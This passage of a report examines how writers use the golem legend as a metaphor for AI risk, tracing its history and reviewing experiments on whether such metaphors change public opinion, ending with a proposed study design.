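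A newsletter and a website use the golem without warning of much. AGI Friday's *Call 'em Golems* (2026) proposes "golem" as an everyday word for a language model, because it sounds like "go LLM" and because special text brings both to life. The writer got the idea from a colleague and doesn't mention Harris and Raskin. Global Voices' *The Golem* (2025) is mainly about American comics. It quotes Stan Lee, who helped to create the Hulk, as saying that the Hulk is a golem, and links the young Jewish creators of Superman to the wish for a protector. It turns to AI only at the end, and not in response to any particular event. The biblical scholar Ronald Hendel suggests that the golem's silence shows the imperfection of something humans made, and that AI may similarly lack a soul or self-consciousness. The article then notes that AI systems are remarkably good at language, but doesn't discuss whether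 this weakens the analogy.

### Arguments that need the legend

A few writers outside the Jewish press base their whole argument on the golem. Beyond Berlin's *When AI builds itself, Prague's Golem awakens* responded to Anthropic's 5 June 2026 paper about AI that designs its own successors. Anthropic wrote that more than 80% of its code now came from its model Claude, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

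The essay draws two lessons from Loew. He tells his new golem that it cannot talk, because only God can give speech. The writer explains that people recognize each other as persons through speech, so they could not tell a creature with perfect speech from a person. People gave machines speech anyway, and teenagers now call them friends. Loew also stops the golem every Friday before sunset, which the writer compares to Anthropic's call for a pause.

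The essay's point about speech is a good one, and it reverses the usual objection, shared by Mitch Marcus, that a talking machine couldn't be a golem. In the essay, speech is the ability that the golem's maker was wise enough to withhold. But the scene largely follows the tradition of Yudl Rosenberg's invented tales, so it shows what modern storytellers thought about speech, not what the historical Loew "understood", as the essay puts it.

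The comparison is weaker for the pause. Loew gave up one day's work a week and had no competitors, whereas Anthropic wanted an option that rivals could use together. The essay quotes the reason this is hard, which is that whoever carries on while the others pause could take the lead. It also quotes Anthropic's remark that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the legend offers no way to check whether others have stopped. The essay is more pointed about Anthropic itself, which filed to sell shares the same week: "They warn about the Golem. They continue to animate it."

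The writer also thinks *Sefer Yetzirah*'s combinations of letters match language models so well that there may be only one way to generate language. This claim goes much too far, because medieval mystics recited every combination in a fixed order, whereas a model learns from human writing which combinations are likely. The essay's comparison with Gustav Meyrink's 1915 novel *Der Golem* is better. The novel's golem comes from the buried fears and wishes of the whole community, and a model trained on millions of people's words resembles it in some ways.

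Joan Cwaik's *El golem no contestaba* ("The golem didn't answer"), a 2026 column in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, responds to a papal audience at the Vatican. Pope Leo XIV had told AI researchers there that giving rights to AI systems could hide human responsibility. Cwaik writes that Jewish tradition already had an answer, from the Talmud's silent man to the golem of Prague. In his reading, somebody behind every machine has to take charge of what it does.

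The Talmud's story supports him. When Rava's man doesn't answer, Rabbi Zera immediately traces him to his makers, whereas a chatbot that answers politely and says "I" makes it easier to forget the company behind it. The story doesn't address what a maker owes to anyone, though.

The medieval historian Eleanor Janega uses the legend to criticize the people who issue the warnings. Her essay *On AI and the golem* appeared on Going Medieval in 2025, when AI companies were training models on writers' work without paying them and telling historians that software would soon replace them. She draws on the scholar Moshe Idel's idea that golem stories strengthened a hierarchy in which those with deep knowledge of Hebrew had the greatest powers. In her view, the AI leaders who signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction were casting themselves as Rabbi Loew. This implies, she argues, that the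 public must respect them and investors must fund them because they alone understand a dangerous secret.

This explains why a company might enjoy sounding dangerous, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. It also fits the 2026 warnings less well, because Veiga's two researchers had left Anthropic, and a company preparing to sell shares has to tell investors about its risks anyway.

Janega also retells a children's story by Peter Sís. A boy who always wants more porridge watches the golem until he learns how to give it orders. One Friday, when Loew has forgotten to remove the shem, the boy tells the golem to make porridge but doesn't know how to make it stop. Porridge floods the street and the synagogue, and the congregation escapes to high ground in the cemetery. Janega compares the flood to the bad AI pictures that fill the internet. She adds that the golem saves nobody any work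 if a human has to watch it the whole time.

The flood is a good image for easily made pictures, since the trouble comes from their quantity and from users who don't want to stop. The point about work is too strong, because checking something often takes less time than making it. Her claim that AI can't make discoveries is also outdated. Within a year, AGI Friday described how GPT-5.4 had solved an open mathematical problem with an exceptionally elegant proof.

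### Two scholarly golems

In *Altman's Golem* (2026), Nathaniel Laywine and Victoria Simon propose renaming ChatGPT after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their proposal comes amid the "arms race" between technology companies that followed the chatbot's release. They trace a line from the rabbi of Prague through Norbert Wiener to Altman, and want to stress through the name that makers have an ethical duty to reduce the risks. They are particularly concerned that ChatGPT gets culturally specific humor wrong and handles overlapping identities badly, which may spread stereotypes and erase cultures.

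The argument depends as much on the word "Altman's" as on the golem. "ChatGPT" sounds like a piece of equipment, whereas with "Altman's" people know whom to complain to. But the name makes one man stand for thousands of employees, investors and raters, which hides most of the long chain of choices that Craig Frank described. A clumsy joke about somebody's culture is also an unusual fault in a golem, because it harms people by misrepresenting them, while the golems of legend flood houses and smash things.

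Clemens Apprich, a media theorist at the University of Applied Arts Vienna, uses the golem more abstractly in *Errant Intelligence*, a 2026 book on machine learning. He opens with the golem of Prague and Scholem's 1965 speech, which ended with a request that the new computer develop peacefully and not destroy the world. Apprich writes that code brought both the golem and the computer to life, and that in both it carries a trace of destruction. He is most interested in the golem as "errant", wandering between life and death and between what people do and don't regard as intelligent. He uses this idea to introduce a history of machines that have never fit the story of steady progress toward an artificial brain.

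"Errant" can also mean "making errors", and the rest of the book depends more on that meaning. Apprich argues that deviations and inconsistencies are fundamental to discovering new knowledge, and that AI is collective rather than autonomous because it rests on hidden labor and built-in assumptions. The golem introduces his argument and supplies its key word, but a reader could accept his theory of error without the legend. The legend even conflicts with the theory, because its rabbis treat a golem's deviations as a reason to destroy it. In 2020, Vudka had similarly looked to the golem for alternatives to controlling machines or fighting them.

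### From Jewish figure to general emblem

Long before computers, non-Jewish writers used the golem as a symbol of threat, and they often meant a threat from Jews. Gelbin traces this use through German literature. In 1614 Samuel Brenz, a Jewish convert to Christianity, reportedly blamed golems on Jewish sorcery. A century later the Christian scholar Johann Jakob Schudt connected them with sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". His account strongly influenced the Romantics, who were worried about machines and mass production and, in Gelbin's reading, shifted part of that worry onto Jews.

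Gelbin's clearest example is Achim von Arnim's 1812 novella *Isabella of Egypt*. Arnim belonged to a dining club that excluded Jews and even converts from Judaism and their children. In his story, a Polish rabbi makes a female golem, Bella, as a double of Isabella, whom the future emperor Charles V loves. Bella looks like Isabella but shares the greed and deceitfulness that Arnim gives the rabbi. Gelbin sees the silent, monstrous golem as a forerunner of later antisemitism, such as Richard Wagner's claim in 1850 that Jews could only imitate German culture, not create it. Beyond Berlin quotes Meyrink's golem novel with admiration, but its golem has a "yellow complexion and mongoloid features", and Gelbin reads it as a stereotype of the Eastern European Jew.

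Jewish writers repeatedly reclaimed the golem. In one of the Prague tales of the 1840s, Loew is a skilled mechanic whose golem is an automaton, and he comes to no harm. Scholem wrote a poem in 1915 lamenting what Meyrink had done with the golem, and fifty years later he named an Israeli computer after it as a sign of Jewish achievement. The comparison with computers is therefore partly Jewish in origin, which may be one reason so few people find it offensive.

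None of the writers found for this report objects to the AI comparison because of this history. Marcus, Student and Kalman have other reasons for their doubts. Gelbin comes closest to such an objection. She describes a 2014 British stage show, *Golem*, which warns about smartphones and never mentions Jews, but whose title is printed in vaguely Hebrew lettering on a yellow background. She doubts that anyone can remove the golem's demonic associations from popular culture, and asks what happens when a hopeful vision of AI erases histories of oppression.

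The columns of 2026 are mostly free of the old hostility. Szentgyörgyi admires Loew, Pehe's Loew is sensible enough to be afraid, and the golem in Zavtra is an American military computer. Rosenberg's Loew made a golem because Christians were accusing Jews of murder, but the columns leave out this reason. Szentgyörgyi's Loew wants help with heavy work, and Pehe doesn't say what his golem is for. Beyond Berlin is an exception, as it quotes Elie Wiesel, who survived Auschwitz, wishing in 1983 that there had been a golem "in more than one place".

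The older meaning could still return through the way a story portrays the golem's maker. A story about a man with secret knowledge who gets rich by releasing a monster on the world is uncomfortably close to what antisemites have said about Jews for centuries. Janega's priestly class and Szentgyörgyi's profit-seekers are people in a particular industry, and neither writer suggests that they are Jewish. The name "Altman's Golem" is riskier because Altman is Jewish and it links him personally to a Jewish monster. Laywine and Simon clearly don't intend this, since they want to protect people from stereotypes. But people can repeat the nickname without reading the chapter that explains it, and "OpenAI's golem" would put the responsibility on the makers just as well.

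## What does the golem do for a warning, and does it change minds?

Writers who warn about AI can choose many images besides the golem, such as Pandora's box and Čapek's newts. Comparing several versions of one warning is enough to show what each image implies, but finding out whether it changes readers' minds takes experiments. There are some good experiments about AI, though nobody seems to have published one that tests the golem.

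### One warning, four ways

Here is a plain warning, followed by the same warning with three different images.

- No image: A company has released an AI system without fully testing what it can do.
- Golem: A company has made a golem to help around the house and sent it out into the street, without finding out how strong it is.
- Stochastic parrot: A company has put a stochastic parrot behind the counter, without listening to everything it has learned to repeat.
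- Alien: A company has let an alien mind into our homes, without finding out what it can do.

| Question | No image | Golem | Stochastic parrot | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | The company | A particular person who knew the procedure | Nobody, though somebody taught it to talk | Nobody on Earth |
| Does it want anything? | The sentence leaves this open | Usually not; it carries out orders | No | Probably, but we can't tell what |
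| Who is to blame? | The company | The maker | Whoever sells its talk as knowledge | The alien, or whoever let it in |
| What should people do? | Test it before release | Keep the means of stopping it within reach | Check what it says | Keep it out, or watch it closely |

The plain sentence works fairly well because it identifies the company and the remedy follows directly from the complaint. It still carries some imagery, though. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from the start, and that scientists who talk earnestly about "thinking machines" are drawing on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. A reader of the plain version may therefore still picture a robot.

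The parrot suits this warning badly, because testing a system that can only repeat things won't reveal many surprising abilities. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which lists 55 comparisons and what each one emphasizes to policymakers, connects the parrot with bias, mimicry and fundamental limits. The parrot works much better in a warning about trusting a chatbot's answers, which is how the people who coined the metaphor used it.

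The alien also conveys danger, but it has no human maker. In the same list, it stands for inhumanity, incomprehensibility and deception. Its one advantage over the golem is that nobody expects an alien to be good and bad at the same things as a person, which fits the "jagged" abilities Mitchell describes. But people don't usually ask who was negligent in building an alien, and they can't ask for a better one next year.

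### What the golem adds and leaves out

Of the four versions, only the golem includes a particular person as the maker, a good purpose and a known way to stop the creation. Rosen includes the good purpose and the way to stop it in his own description of the golem, whose existence he calls "conditional and revocable".

The golem's good purpose is probably the most underrated of these. It lets a writer criticize a company without calling anyone there a villain, and its employees may find such a warning easier to listen to. It also keeps the company from using good intentions as an excuse, because the rabbis of Chelm and Prague meant well too.

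In the stories, people stop the golem through the word on its forehead, so a reader who knows this can ask whether anybody at the company can still stop the AI system. The same warning without the golem leads only to testing, which doesn't help much once the system has been released. But the detail about the forehead may also reassure people, since in most of the stories somebody does stop the golem.

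The golem image leaves out at least as much as it adds, including the thousands of people behind a model, the race between companies, the copies of open models and the users who give the orders. Someone who took the legend literally would look for one person responsible for an AI model, like the rabbi who made the golem, and urge that person to be careful. They would also feel safe once the model was shut down, as the golem is when a letter is erased.

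A writer can add the missing parts, for example by saying that several rabbis are racing to build golems, that strangers may give the golems orders, and that one rabbi has handed out the recipe. But the legend itself then adds little to the warning, and a reader who didn't know it would find the warning easier to follow without the golem.

The golem isn't among the 55 comparisons that the Institute for Law & AI lists. The closest are "our creation", which suggests that people owe AI the duties of a parent; "slave", which suggests that they own and direct it completely; and "supernatural entity", which suggests a force beyond their control. A golem has something of all three, and these comparisons lead to quite different policies.

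The review argues that some comparisons suit a given purpose better than others, without calling any simply wrong. It warns that a comparison can miss an important trait of a technology or suggest one that isn't there, and that lawmakers who rely on such a comparison may write ineffective or even dangerous laws. A law inspired only by the golem might require an off switch but fail to cover copies of the AI.

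### Crime as a beast or a virus

Many writers on metaphor assume that metaphors are powerful. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) sorts the metaphors of political debate into 49 types and calls well-chosen ones "highly persuasive". *The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026), citing Mitchell among others, says that calling AI a calculator, an oracle or an overlord affects whether people trust it too much or fear it needlessly.

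Much of this confidence goes back to experiments about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it. According to *Study shows how metaphors shape the debate about crime fighting* (2011), those who read about a beast were about 20 percent more likely to suggest enforcement, such as more police. The gap between political parties was only about half as large. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime figures instead.

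The theory behind this is that readers think about a problem as they would about the thing it is compared to. They would want to hunt down a problem described as a beast, and to find the cause of one described as a virus and treat it. Likewise, comparing AI to a golem should make people think of its maker and the off switch, while comparing it to an alien should make them think of defense.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, changed the task by having readers choose from a list of solutions instead of thinking of their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014, and found no effect of the metaphor. They added a version with no metaphor, which the original studies lacked, and versions without the other figurative language that might have reinforced the beast or virus metaphor. In two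 of the experiments, they also asked for readers' preferences beforehand. Readers moved toward enforcement whichever version they read, so reading about crime seems to have been enough to shift their preferences.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that public opinion about crime had shifted since the first studies. When they adjusted their materials for the shift, the metaphors still had an influence in two new experiments. They stressed that such research needs current information about what people already think.

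The effect probably exists in some conditions and is small enough to disappear in others. The Institute for Law & AI points out that even in the original research, most people favored law and order under the virus metaphor too, just by a smaller majority.

### Experiments about AI

The closest thing to a golem experiment is one about Pandora's box. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read the same definition of AI, followed by a sentence about social progress, a "Pandora's box" sentence, both or neither. The researchers then measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, by asking about its development, public funding and a complete ban.

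| Text | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the progress and Pandora groups was statistically significant, and it was small (0.17 standard deviations). Neither group differed significantly from people who read only the definition. Pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who got the Pandora sentence with pictures of murderous machines from *The Terminator* and an *Avengers* film, and highest (2.70) among those who got the progress sentence with pictures of Alexa and Siri.

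The Pandora sentence states that, according to some people, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". It doesn't mention Pandora or a box. So the experiment tested a weak warning without a myth, and we can't tell from it whether a myth would have helped. The participants also answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when few of them had used anything like it.

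A newer experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the wording from that of the message. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. One group read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". Another read the same article without the humanlike wording, which said instead that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read articles about recommendation systems that differed in the same way, and a fifth read openly alarming articles about catastrophic risks. The researchers analyzed 815 people's answers.

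The humanlike wording made almost no difference. With both kinds of technology combined, the evidence favored no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The measures included views on who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it is good for society.

The alarming articles changed some opinions. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for AI's effect on society and about 37 times better for confidence in safety testing.

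Several details make this less encouraging for people who write warnings. The articles didn't shift blame toward or away from users or developers. The result was inconclusive on the loss of human control, the subject of most golem warnings. The alarming group had only 97 people, and the researchers compared their answers before and after the reading rather than with another group's. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after, which could explain part of the change in those answers.

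Hou and colleagues also report strong evidence that people described a chatbot in more humanlike terms after reading the alarming articles. But their Bayes factor for this, 2.671, is smaller than another that they call weak in the next paragraph, so either the number or the description is probably wrong.

They conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Murphy's tweet fits this, since it spread Harris's chemistry story without the word "gollem". But at least one of the alarming articles also used imagery, comparing AI to nuclear weapons and mentioning a ticking clock. And replacing "think" with "mechanisms" is a much smaller change than telling someone a story about a golem.

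Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a stronger treatment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

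People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference was about half a point for both emotional and cognitive abilities, with none for bodily ones such as tiredness. The difference remained when the researchers left out the abilities the video had mentioned. They found the effect again nine months later with 604 new people.

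The machine and tool videos didn't make people see less of a mind in the models. This may be because ratings were already low, since people who hadn't seen the companion video rated the models' emotional abilities at only 1.62. But if a vivid presentation can convince people that a model has a mind more easily than a sober one can convince them it doesn't, disclaimers like Harris's may not work well.

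The videos also affected how much people trusted the models' answers, with trust highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). In the second study, people who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. So a warning can make people more careful even if its image is dull rather than frightening.

A metaphor that leads people to expect little of an AI system can also make them judge it more kindly after using it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) reports this tendency among people who planned a trip with what they thought was an AI system but was really a person typing. Beforehand, they saw a metaphor that made the system sound more or less competent and more or less warm, or they saw no metaphor. A golem could raise or lower expectations, depending on whether the reader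 thinks of a mighty servant or of the word's Yiddish sense, a fool.

### Echoes and amplifiers

The largest set of experiments is in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which reports on surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute advises nonprofits on how to talk about social issues, and it wanted to find effective metaphors for AI, mainly to explain bias. It had first tested seven in interviews, including steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. It recommended two, that AI "echoes" society's biases and that it "amplifies" them.

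Reading that AI echoes the interests of the powerful raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent compared with the control group. When the text said that AI echoes society's biases and didn't mention power, the difference was 1.75 percent and not statistically significant. Describing AI as an amplifier lowered belief that it is unbiased by about 4 percent.

The control group read nothing, so these figures measure the effect of a whole paragraph, in which the metaphor is only a word or two. The echo also did best when the paragraph included information about who holds power, which is content rather than metaphor. The surveys asked about support for particular policies, but the effects the institute cites in favor of its two metaphors are all on beliefs about bias.

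FrameWorks Institute also found that people tend to see technology as neutral and to blame harm on whoever misused it, rather than on the companies that made it. A story about a maker, such as the golem's, could in principle correct this. The institute had some success without a story, by describing the people who choose the data, write the programs and check the results. Two versions of this description lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 percent. But knowing that people are involved is different from blaming them, and the alarming articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment didn't change whom readers blamed. The golem's most distinctive contribution may be to direct blame at the maker, but opinions about blame are hard to change.

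The institute also recommends telling people that AI isn't conscious, because this calmed participants who had feared that it might take over. This is reassuring but isn't a good argument that AI is safe. The golem is a better illustration of the risk, because in most of the stories it has little or no inner life and can still be dangerous.

### The images people choose themselves

Very few people seem to think of a golem without prompting. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They used software to help sort most of these into 20 groups.

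| Image | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Genie, wizard or fortune-teller | 4% |
| Child | 4% |
| God | 1% |
| Character from folklore | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

No group is named after the golem. The folklore group has 78 answers, and its examples are a fairy godmother, Icarus, angels, the devil and a ghost. A few answers naming a golem may be in that group, among the robot answers, or in the roughly one-tenth of answers that fit no group. The question was also about how AI works, which encourages answers like a tool or a search engine more than a danger.

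The survey began two months after Harris and Raskin's talk, and over the following year people's images of AI became friendlier. Answers that treated AI as humanlike rose by 34%, and the warmth of the answers by 41%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The genie is by far the most popular of the magical servants. It closely resembles the literal-minded golem, but it grants the wish of whoever holds the lamp, so the comparison puts the responsibility on the user.

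The metaphors people use for AI correlate with their attitudes toward it. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in people's trust in AI. Adding their metaphors, and how warm, competent and humanlike those metaphors were, raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. But people who already trust AI may be more inclined to call it a friend. Because the metaphors weren't randomly assigned, the survey can't show that they changed anyone's mind.

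Diffusion's *International AI Narratives Research* considers the golem as a metaphor for AI, alongside others such as the co-pilot, servant and oracle. It argues that metaphors get past people's biases, but it doesn't report a test of the golem.

### An experiment that would test the golem

The experiment would give each participant one of seven texts, all of the same length and tone. One would be about something unrelated to AI. The others would be a plain warning, a warning that uses the parrot, one that uses the alien, one that uses the golem without explanation, one that also tells the golem legend in a few sentences, and a second plain warning that states in ordinary words what the golem implies. This last text would say that a particular person built the system, that it was meant to help, and that somebody can still shut it down if they act in time.

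| Comparison | What it would tell us |
|---|---|
| Plain warning and unrelated text | Whether the warning moves anyone at all |
| Unexplained golem and plain warning | Whether the word alone adds anything |
| Golem with the legend and spelled-out warning | Whether the story adds anything to its literal content |
| Golem with the legend, parrot and alien | Whether it matters which image a writer picks |

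The third comparison is the most important, and most experiments so far have not included one like it. If the two texts have the same effect, writers can convey the same ideas without the golem.

Most of the measures already exist. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, asks people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agree that AI requires regulation. It found more support among people who see AI as a high risk, so an image that raises fear might also raise support. Hou and colleagues have people rank the user, the developer and the AI system itself by responsibility for a harm, and ask whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Chen and colleagues' question about intentions would cover whether people think the AI wants anything. Readers should also say in their own words what ought to happen next before they see a list of policies, because the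 list may suggest ideas that the image didn't. A second survey two weeks later would check whether any effects had lasted.

The researchers have to split the audience by how well people know the legend. They should test this in a separate survey some weeks before people read the text, among questions about other legendary creatures. Asking just before the text would give away the purpose, and asking afterwards would be too late because the text would have taught people the answer. An open question such as "What is a golem?" is better than a yes-or-no question, since many people will be thinking of Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* or a stone monster from a game. People who know only the monster should be in a separate group, because they know about the threat but not the maker or the erased letter.

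The experiment would need about 543 people per version, or 3,800 for all seven, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found, 0.17 standard deviations. This estimate assumes a standard comparison, which needs about 15.7/*d*² people per group to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations. Hou and colleagues had between 162 and 191 people in each of their four main groups, so they could easily have missed an effect of that size.

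Comparing people who know the legend with people who don't requires many more participants. If half the readers know it, and the golem's effect differs by 0.17 between the two halves, the experiment needs four times as many people per version, or about 2,170. If only one in ten knows it, the experiment needs about 6,000 per version. It would be cheaper to recruit extra people who are likely to know the story, for instance through Jewish organizations or in Prague. But these people would differ from other readers in many other ways, so a gap between the groups wouldn't prove that the legend caused it. The version that tells the legend helps with this problem because it gives the knowledge to some of the unfamiliar readers at random.

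The answers about turning AI off would be the most interesting, because readers who know that the rabbi erases the letter in time may become more confident that somebody will turn AI off in time too. The golem would then make a warning about loss of control less effective, especially among those who know the story best.
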